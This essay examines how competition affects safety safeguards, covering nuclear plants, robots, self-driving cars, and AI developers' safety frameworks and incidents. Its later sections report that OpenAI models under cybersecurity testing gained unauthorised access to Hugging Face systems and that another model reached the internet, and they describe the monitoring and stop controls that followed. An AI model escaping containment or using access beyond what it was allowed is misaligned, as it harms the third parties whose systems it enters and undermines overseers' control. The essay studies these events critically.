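| Total radiation exposure of workers | −25% |
| Average radiation exposure per worker | −18% |

The estimates for the first three are imprecise, but the data rule out even a moderate increase in any of them. The reactors also produced more electricity after the transfers, and the improvement per unit of electricity was larger and had stronger evidence behind it.

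The likely reason is that an idle reactor loses a lot of money. Nuclear plants had running costs of about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 4.1 cents for fossil-fuel steam plants. If those plants set the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $450,000 a day above its running costs. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of an outage on to its customers, but an owner selling at market prices could not.

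The transfers changed competition, but they also moved reactors to specialised companies that owned several plants and could share experts. Hausman cites Entergy, which flew a specialist and his equipment between reactors on the company jet. Better management may therefore explain much of the improvement, although competition gave the owners a reason to seek it.

A larger limitation is that nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly. Unplanned shutdowns are a sensible warning sign, but they are also what the new owners had most reason to prevent. A company could reduce them while neglecting an emergency pump it rarely needs. The fall in enforcement actions is some evidence against such neglect, since the regulator also inspects emergency equipment. Hausman (2014) also noted that the reactors were ageing and that some might struggle to make a profit in the long term. The study's plants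 earned good money whenever they ran, so its results may not apply to a plant that its owner expects to close, as Union Carbide did at Bhopal.

### What decides the outcome

Competition should protect safety if customers can see how safe a product is and will pay for more safety. But airline passengers cannot inspect an airline's maintenance. Rose argues that an airline may spend too little on safety if it knows more about the risks than its customers, workers and insurers do.

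Customers may prefer less protection even when they can see what they are getting. New York drivers knew whether their cars had passed the emissions test, and many wanted a pass regardless of how much their cars polluted, while other people breathed most of the pollution. Visibility therefore helps only when the customers are also the people at risk. Safety can sometimes improve without it, though. Reactors became safer even though households cannot choose which one supplies their electricity.

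Safety also depends on how much of the cost of injuries a firm bears. Caskey and Ozel found that pressure to meet forecasts was less strongly linked to injuries in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised a firm's insurance costs more, and at firms that relied on government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. These settings may differ in other ways, but all three make injuries more expensive or harder for managers to ignore.

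Nuclear owners bear only part of the cost of a catastrophe. In 2010, American law required them to buy $375 million of insurance, and after an accident anywhere in the country they could owe up to about $112 million more per reactor. With 104 reactors, the insurance and these additional payments came to roughly $12 billion, and the federal government would cover any claims beyond that. An owner would also lose a valuable reactor, which gives it a strong reason to be careful, but that reason is no stronger when more people live nearby.

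It also matters whether a failure stops production. At a reactor it often does, partly because the plant must shut down when equipment that the regulator classes as safety-related fails, and stay shut down until it works again. Even a broken backup pump can therefore reduce the day's income. The Bhopal plant could run without refrigeration, so switching it off caused no losses before the night of the leak.

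The emergency brake on the Mottarone cable car kept interrupting the service, which gave the staff a reason to clamp it open. Reactor owners also wanted to avoid interruptions, but that led them to improve their maintenance.

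## Robots and self-driving cars

Factory robots have traditionally worked inside a fence. Anyone who opens the gate to free a stuck part trips a switch that cuts the robot's power. Production stops until someone closes the gate and restarts the machine, but the fence protects people even if the robot's program is faulty.

A robot that hands parts to a worker cannot be fenced off from that worker. It must either stop before it reaches the worker or keep any contact too gentle to cause injury. Both methods depend on sensors and software.

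### Distance and force

A robot that keeps its distance from people needs room to stop, as the cutting machine with the light beam did, but the robot may also be moving toward the person. The beam had to be 80 centimetres from a blade that took half a second to stop. Suppose a robot arm also takes half a second to stop, 0.1 to react and 0.4 to brake, and approaches at 1 metre a second. It travels 10 centimetres before it brakes and about 20 while braking. Added to the original 80, this means it must start reacting when the person is 1.1 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor errors. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, has built a system that projects this boundary around the robot as a curtain of light and uses cameras to detect when someone enters.

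Limiting force is harder because it depends on which part of the body the robot hits. In a simple model that treats the body as a spring, the peak force is the robot's speed multiplied by the square root of the product of its moving mass and the body's stiffness. An arm with a moving mass of 5 kilograms, travelling at half a metre a second, exerts a peak force of about 180 newtons on a body part with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. Doubling the speed doubles the force, and so does hitting a part that is four times as stiff. In *Collaborative Robotics*, Falco, Marvel and Norcross (2012) described a test device that gives way like different parts of the body and measures the force of a collision.

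The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, covers both methods. Its 2025 edition has one part for manufacturers and another for the firms that install robots, and it includes rules on human–robot collaboration that used to be in a separate document, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). ANSI, the American standards institute, lists new cybersecurity requirements and a test of the maximum force that certain robots can exert. Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* reports that the new edition requires more than twenty safety functions, up from a few in the 2011 edition.

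The equipment maker IDEC points out that a robot cannot be "collaborative" by itself, because approval under the standard applies to the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper may be dangerous with a knife.

Robots' safety circuits previously needed a category 3 architecture, in which no single fault disables the protection. This usually means two parallel channels. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* explains that the standard no longer requires category 3 if the calculated probability of a dangerous failure per hour is low enough.

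This could be an equivalent replacement, since a very reliable single channel may be safer than two poor ones. But that depends on calculating the failure rate correctly. If a channel fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, 10,000 robots running 5,000 hours a year will have about five such failures a year. If the true rate is ten times higher, they will have about 50. With two independent channels, the second would usually still work when the first failed, so an error in the calculation would matter much less.

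Replacing a fence with sensors makes people's safety depend on software, as removing the Therac-25's interlocks did. The new robot standard at least sets requirements for the functions that replace the fence, but these requirements are harder to apply when artificial intelligence chooses the robot's movements. Fraunhofer IFF wrote in 2025 that there was no way yet to ensure the safety of such movements in line with the standards, which is one reason it monitors the space around the robot instead.

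### When cutting the power is dangerous

An ordinary robot arm is bolted to the floor, and brakes lock its joints when the power goes off, so cutting the power makes it safe in most emergencies. But a two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance. Without power, it may fall on the person the emergency stop was supposed to protect.

If a robot 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kilograms toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot might crumple at the knees and fall more slowly, but it could still hit anyone within about 1.7 metres.

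A better emergency stop might make the robot crouch or sit before switching off. But the motors, balance sensors and at least some of the software must then keep working for another second or two, even if one of them caused the emergency. A separate controller and battery could restore some of the stop's independence, but would add weight and complexity.

Existing standards did not cover this hazard. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 did not address the risks of robots moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excluded robots that have to balance. The version on the website of MTA, a British manufacturing association, adds that companies were already using such machines. Companies had therefore started using robots that the standards did not fully cover, even though no one had relaxed the rules.

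Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. By June 2026 ISO had a committee draft out for consultation, an early stage when the requirements can still change. The draft covers robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part, on installation, will follow.

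Home robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, and a revised edition was awaiting approval in June 2026. In 2025, Prather argued in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlooked balance and contact with untrained users. A factory can train its workers to stay clear of where a robot could fall, but a family can't rely on a toddler to do the same.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

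Figure AI, a California company, makes humanoid robots for factories and plans to sell them for homes. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that the company dismissed several of his safety proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns.

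In *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Landymore reports that Gruendel says he measured impacts from the Figure 02 robot at twenty times the pain threshold and estimated their force at more than twice what would fracture an adult skull. Gruendel also says a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

A robot strong enough to break a skull is not necessarily unsafe, because it can be fenced off, as many industrial arms are. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* describes a more serious allegation, that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops.

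Gruendel also alleges several losses of protection over time:

- The chief engineer "gutted" a safety plan that the company had shown to investors.
- The company removed a safety feature because the chief engineer disliked its appearance.
- The company stopped work on certifying the emergency stop.
- The chief executive's weekly safety meetings with him became fortnightly, then monthly, then quarterly.

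Figure calls the allegations falsehoods and says it fired Gruendel for poor performance. Gruendel says the company cited a change in business direction when it fired him, weeks after giving him a good review and a raise. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) adds that the complaint describes no formal system for tracking near misses. If Figure had no such system, it may lack the records that would best show whether its robots were becoming safer.

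Even if the allegations are accurate, some of the alleged conduct has more than one possible explanation. A company might abandon an emergency-stop certification to save time, or because a conventional stop would make its robot fall over. The second reason would be legitimate if engineers replaced the stop with something equally protective.

### Tempe, 2018

Self-driving cars lost similar layers of protection several years earlier. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a Volvo XC90, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

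NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Response |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
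| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The employee took the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its employees to watch for them.

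Uber had weakened the car's emergency braking in three ways. First, it switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, as reported by the Los Angeles Times (2018), the purpose was to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior".

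Second, Uber's software waited one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It did not alert the employee during the delay. Third, it would not brake hard if doing so could only soften a crash, not prevent it. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 43 miles an hour. Had it immediately braked as hard as the software allowed, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 miles an hour instead of 39. That estimate ignores Uber's separate limit on how quickly braking could build up.

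Volvo simulated the accident with its own system switched on and varied Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But a British research group also found in a track test that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

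The delay may have been reasonable for experimental software that often detected hazards where there were none. But it made safety depend much more on the person at the wheel, and Uber had recently weakened that safeguard too.

### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two employees. One watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told the NTSB that this change allowed it to put more test cars on the road.

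The tablet took over the second employee's official job, but nothing replaced a second person's ability to spot hazards and remind the driver to pay attention. The tablet also gave the driver a new reason to look away from the road.

During the Tempe trip, the employee spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. If a second employee had been equally distracted at unrelated times, both would have been looking away only about 12% of the time. Two bored people might have distracted each other, but even an imperfect second observer would probably have helped. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

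The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing one. It also cited research showing that people monitor automation badly, and worse as failures become rarer. Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Improving the software can therefore make the human safeguard less reliable, even if no rule changes.

Uber had some warning of this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using their phones, fired nine and retrained the others. The true number may have been much higher, because managers rarely checked the cameras inside the cars unless someone reported a problem. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.

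Removing the second operator counts as erosion because it let Uber run more test cars without evidence that the road was less dangerous. Switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking is harder to attribute to production pressure. It somewhat supports the claim that complexity makes safeguards harder to keep, because keeping both Volvo's braking and Uber's self-driving system active meant redesigning how they worked together. Uber did this within nine months of the crash by changing its radar frequencies and working with Volvo on which system's command should take priority. It also removed the one-second delay, brought back the second operator and created a safety department. It resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, and reported no increase in false alarms.

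Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission to test or to explain how it would manage these risks. The NTSB recommended that the state require both. It also asked the federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require companies to submit safety reports, which were voluntary at the time.

### Cruise, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over. The car dragged her about 20 feet and left her seriously injured.

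Pulling over is normally a safeguard, because a car stopped in the road can block traffic or cause another crash. In the Cruise case, however, pulling over created a new danger, as cutting the power to a walking robot can. This looks more like a design failure than erosion, because Cruise had not removed an earlier protection.

Cruise then weakened a different safeguard, the regulators' ability to learn what had happened. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had initially shown it video only up to the first stop, but Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that connection problems had interfered with the playback in some meetings with officials, and that employees who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it because they had meant to rely on the video to show it.

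California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000 for that. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing permission to operate was a far greater threat to Cruise than the fines, just as the production limit was for Boeing.

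### Removing the human monitor

Every robotaxi company eventually wants to remove the employee who watches the road, because paying one person per car makes the service about as expensive as a taxi.

A good safety record with a monitor on board does not justify removing the monitor unless the company also counts how often the monitor took over and estimates what would have happened otherwise. Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether the cars are safe. American roads have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company's cars would need to drive about 230 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe by that measure.

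Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began giving some rides without one in January 2026. Outsiders had little basis for judging whether removing the employee was justified, because Tesla withheld the crash descriptions in its 2025 reports to NHTSA. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with the company's driver-assistance software, after reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. The investigation concerns software closely related to that of the robotaxis, but it does not directly measure their safety, because the cars under investigation have a human driver who is supposed to supervise.

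### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published much more evidence. In 2025 its researchers compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel with estimated rates for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. They also had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

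Waymo employees did the analysis, and the benchmark for human drivers requires assumptions because people do not report every minor crash. But the crash data came from reports that NHTSA requires and outsiders can examine. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found a similar advantage in insurance claims, which do not depend on crash reports. There were 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

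These figures are strong evidence that a company can compete for customers and still run a service much safer than human driving. They do not show that competition made Waymo safer. A rival under more financial pressure might not do as well, because Waymo had a wealthy parent that could afford years of testing. The 56.7 million miles are also too few for a firm conclusion about deaths, since human drivers would average fewer than one over that distance at the national rate.

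A low overall crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin reported many similar violations, some after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a recall that December. None of the reported violations had injured a child, so they did not affect the injury figures.

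## AI developers: whether the same argument applies

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models face much lighter outside control than robotaxi companies, whose permits California can take away. The best known, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have each published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangers the company tests for and the protections it will apply. If tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company might have to filter the model's answers and guard its software better against theft before release.

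Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that such protections are liable to erode. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. In other industries, safeguards eroded under four conditions: production pressure, false assurance from past success, safety information that did not reach the people making decisions, and weak outside oversight.
2. AI developers meet all four conditions.
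3. AI developers' safeguards will therefore tend to erode too, even if everyone follows the procedures in good faith.

Barkett and colleagues concede that the evidence so far fits this conclusion but does not prove it. The evidence also fits the explanation that companies are learning under difficult conditions.

### Whether the conditions led to erosion elsewhere

The first step rests mainly on *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, which Barkett and colleagues chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that three disasters can show how erosion works but not how often these conditions lead to it. They also cite a 2023 review of 33 studies, which found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. But researchers who look for normalized deviance in a dangerous industry will usually find some. Nobody has yet done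 a fair test, which would also count organisations that met all four conditions and kept their safeguards.

At least three of the four conditions were present together in the Boeing case: the company was hurrying to answer Airbus, its own employees did much of the checking, and FAA staff had only partial information about MCAS. This casts doubt on the paper's claim that AI developers are in a worse position because the conditions appeared singly in the older cases and now appear together.

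The first step is therefore reasonable as a claim that production pressure tends to weaken protection. It does not establish a rate, and there are exceptions, since some nuclear reactors became safer after their owners began to compete.

### Whether AI developers meet them

Weak outside oversight is the easiest condition to demonstrate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can reject the advice. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing employees certifying Boeing aircraft. They add that the knowledge needed to judge a new model comes from building it, so outsiders fall further behind each year. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the leading developers largely set their own rules. This is starting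 to change. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

AI developers also face production pressure. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes a dispute from early 2026 in which Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The episode shows how quickly a rival can step in, but Anthropic kept its limits even though it lost an important customer.

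Barkett and colleagues go further and say that the burden of proof has reversed, so that people who want to wait must now prove danger, as they had to on the night before *Challenger*'s launch. OpenAI's stated procedure is the opposite. A model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). However, most of these requirements were introduced after a serious incident in July 2026, and outsiders can't easily see how strictly managers apply them.

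Most of the evidence that safety information fails to reach decision makers comes from people who have left AI companies. Barkett and colleagues name Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, former OpenAI employees who publicly criticised the company. Several such accounts describe standards slipping as release after release caused no visible harm. People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of the staff, but their accounts carry more weight if they independently agree on details. Anthropic has some protection against such communication failures because its employees can report violations anonymously and most can read its risk assessments unredacted.

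The paper's claim of false assurance, that companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety, has the weakest support. OpenAI's framework warns that a company may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. Although nothing had gone wrong, Anthropic turned on stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low.

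### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted something similar. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, explains that version 3.0 dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026.

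The pledge had already become weaker by then:

| Version | What Anthropic said about rivals |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It might lower its protections if a rival reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It would delay a dangerous model only while it believed it had a significant lead |

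This looks a lot like drift, since each step is easier to defend than all of them together. The last condition is also awkward because Anthropic's promise to delay now lapses when the race is close, which is the most dangerous kind of race in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company could not provide some of the later protections alone. For instance, the research organisation RAND considers its highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic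 also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it for about a year. He believed the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop work, so staff were under pressure to conclude that it had not. Silicon Valley Bank's managers faced a similar temptation when their model of interest-rate risk produced an unwelcome result.

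These are serious reasons, but none is evidence that the hazard is smaller. The first suggests that the hazard is harder to measure, which would normally justify more caution. Dropping the pledge therefore counts as erosion unless something else provides equivalent protection. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding goals. It also promises to match a rival's better protections if the cost is similar. The public can learn from the reports that a model is dangerous, but the reports don't keep the model off the market.

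Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did not lower any protection already in force, and Anthropic now promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and its pledge to do so was already conditional because it included an exception for rivals. They first disliked the change but came to think that an honest statement was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic is assessing its own work, since it must seek outside review of its reports only in narrow circumstances, and that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

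Some less prominent changes resemble the older cases more closely. According to its list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That reason is sensible, but so were airlines' reasons for stretching maintenance intervals. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision to the standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

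The third change concerned models that can do AI research. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could double the pace of AI progress. NASA made a comparable change when it stopped counting cracked turbine blades as failures. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its Risk Reports may cover much of what the old policy required it to explain.

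Later revisions went partly the other way. Version 3.1, in April, stated more clearly that Anthropic remained free to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The non-binding goals have also led to some work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic had set itself the goal of having the system do at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to look for such weaknesses, and had been moderately confident of reaching it.

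### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit that it is making the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition is weaker than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts at some crime and a rival's stop only half. A criminal who tries both models has about a 50.5% chance of succeeding, assuming the attempts are independent. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they stopped only 60%, they would still be better than the rival's, but the criminal's chance would rise to 70%. The condition on overall risk should rule out such a change, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

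Fortune (2025) reported another apparent loosening, this time at OpenAI. The company had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, but its new policy allowed "high-risk" models with suitable safeguards. The change is smaller than it looks, because the earlier limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while "high" now describes what the model could do without them. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger. It said the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

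A framework can also weaken through the way its developer interprets it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as having high cybersecurity capability. The group said OpenAI had not applied the required safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also carry out long tasks without human direction, and that it believed this model could not. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and denied breaking the law.

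The framework requires the safeguards for large-scale internal use of any model with high cyber capability, with no exception for models with little autonomy. But the accompanying description of the danger refers to high cyber capability combined with long-range autonomy. The public record does not show whether OpenAI meant long-range autonomy to be a condition and drafted the requirement poorly, or narrowed a safeguard when it became inconvenient.

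### The AI Safety Index

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Some cited rivals as a reason. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

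Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI fell from C+ to C. Of the eight companies the Future of Life Institute had also graded the previous winter, four received lower grades, three kept the same grade and only Meta improved. The grades are expert opinions about policies and practices and are not based on accident counts. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, and the reviewers chose how much weight to give each item. The finding about pause pledges is better supported than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new documents.

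The index also found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it excludes the most important incident of the year and OpenAI's response.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The damage was limited, but OpenAI handled its safeguards and warnings much as organisations had in several older cases.

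OpenAI had fewer layers of protection in place than an ordinary user would have encountered, because its framework calls for testing dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. This is reasonable, since refusals would hide what the model can do, but it makes safety depend more on containment and monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools.

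OpenAI also had warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which summarises the company's technical report. Around the end of May, an internal team saw models going online when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

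This fits Barkett and colleagues' argument fairly well. People saw behaviour that the rules forbade, judged it tolerable and carried on. If the staff on duty did not know what their colleagues had seen in May, information also failed to reach the people making the decision. But the same caution applies here as to Three Mile Island, where one important memo stood out only after the accident. Nobody can say how unreasonable the staff's decision was without knowing how many other alerts they received that month and how many were harmless.

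It is unclear whether OpenAI lost a protection it once had, since the gaps in monitoring seem to have existed from the start. The models are better described as having outgrown their containment, much as a lift car can become too heavy for its ropes.

OpenAI's response took time and computing power. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. It expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, that leaves about a sixth less computing power for the work.

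Another trigger for the slowdown was a model called Astra. The Axios article *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its framework. The company slowed Astra's development, as the framework required, so a voluntary policy did hold the company back. But the wording left room for argument. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, yet some work on Astra continued under new controls. This partial pause complied if those controls were adequate, or if being unable to rule out a level is different from reaching it.

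The clearest sign that OpenAI had learned was its response to a second incident. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, whereas in June its staff had let a single test continue. The company has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But the model's internet access also shows that containment still had a gap two months after the Hugging Face incident.

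### Learning or erosion?

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test for whether changes to companies' policies reflect learning or eroding safeguards. Revisions should follow new safety information if companies are learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if their safeguards are eroding. They also expect erosion to make the wording more permissive and to entrench clauses about rivals.

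Dates alone cannot settle much, because competitive events are so frequent. Suppose rivals release important models at random times, averaging two every 30 days. A revision that had nothing to do with competition would still come within 30 days of such a release about 86% of the time. The direction of each change and the reason for it are more informative:

| Date | Change | Protection | Reason or preceding event |
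|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic tests every six months instead of three | Weaker | Rushed testing and a missed deadline |
| October 2024 | Anthropic broadens its exception for rivals | Weaker | Competition |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause on rivals | Weaker | Competition |
| May 2025 | Anthropic turns on ASL-3 protections | Stronger | It could no longer show that biological risk was low |
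| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from the security standard | Weaker | It was about to apply the standard |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Weaker | Competition, ambiguous tests and slow governments |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives its trust more say over outside reviews | Stronger | Unclear |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and extends monitoring | Stronger | Hugging Face and Astra's test results |
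| September 2026 | OpenAI halts training for 11 days | Stronger | A second containment failure |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Stronger | The model fell short of its safety standards |

Most of the tightening followed new safety information, as the learning account predicts. None of the loosening in the table followed evidence that models had become less dangerous, and the three changes that concern rivals fit the erosion account well. Both processes are therefore probably happening at once. Competition has weakened promises about what companies will do later, while tests and incidents have led companies to strengthen the protections they use now.

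Several entries remain ambiguous. Karnofsky's account of distorted judgement reflects real learning about how the old policy worked, even though the main argument for dropping the pledge was about rivals. OpenAI's tightening may reflect outside pressure as well as learning, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also released a later version of Astra in November. It may have held the model back until it met the standard, or relaxed the standard to meet a release date. Only the test results could show which happened.

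Both companies publicly supported a slower pace in September 2026. Lehane wrote that if OpenAI could not meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities, the standards should come first. He also said that recent jumps in capability had led OpenAI to support bills it had not endorsed before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in November that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. These statements could reflect learning, but they could also reflect competition, because a company that has already slowed down benefits if the law makes its rivals do the same.

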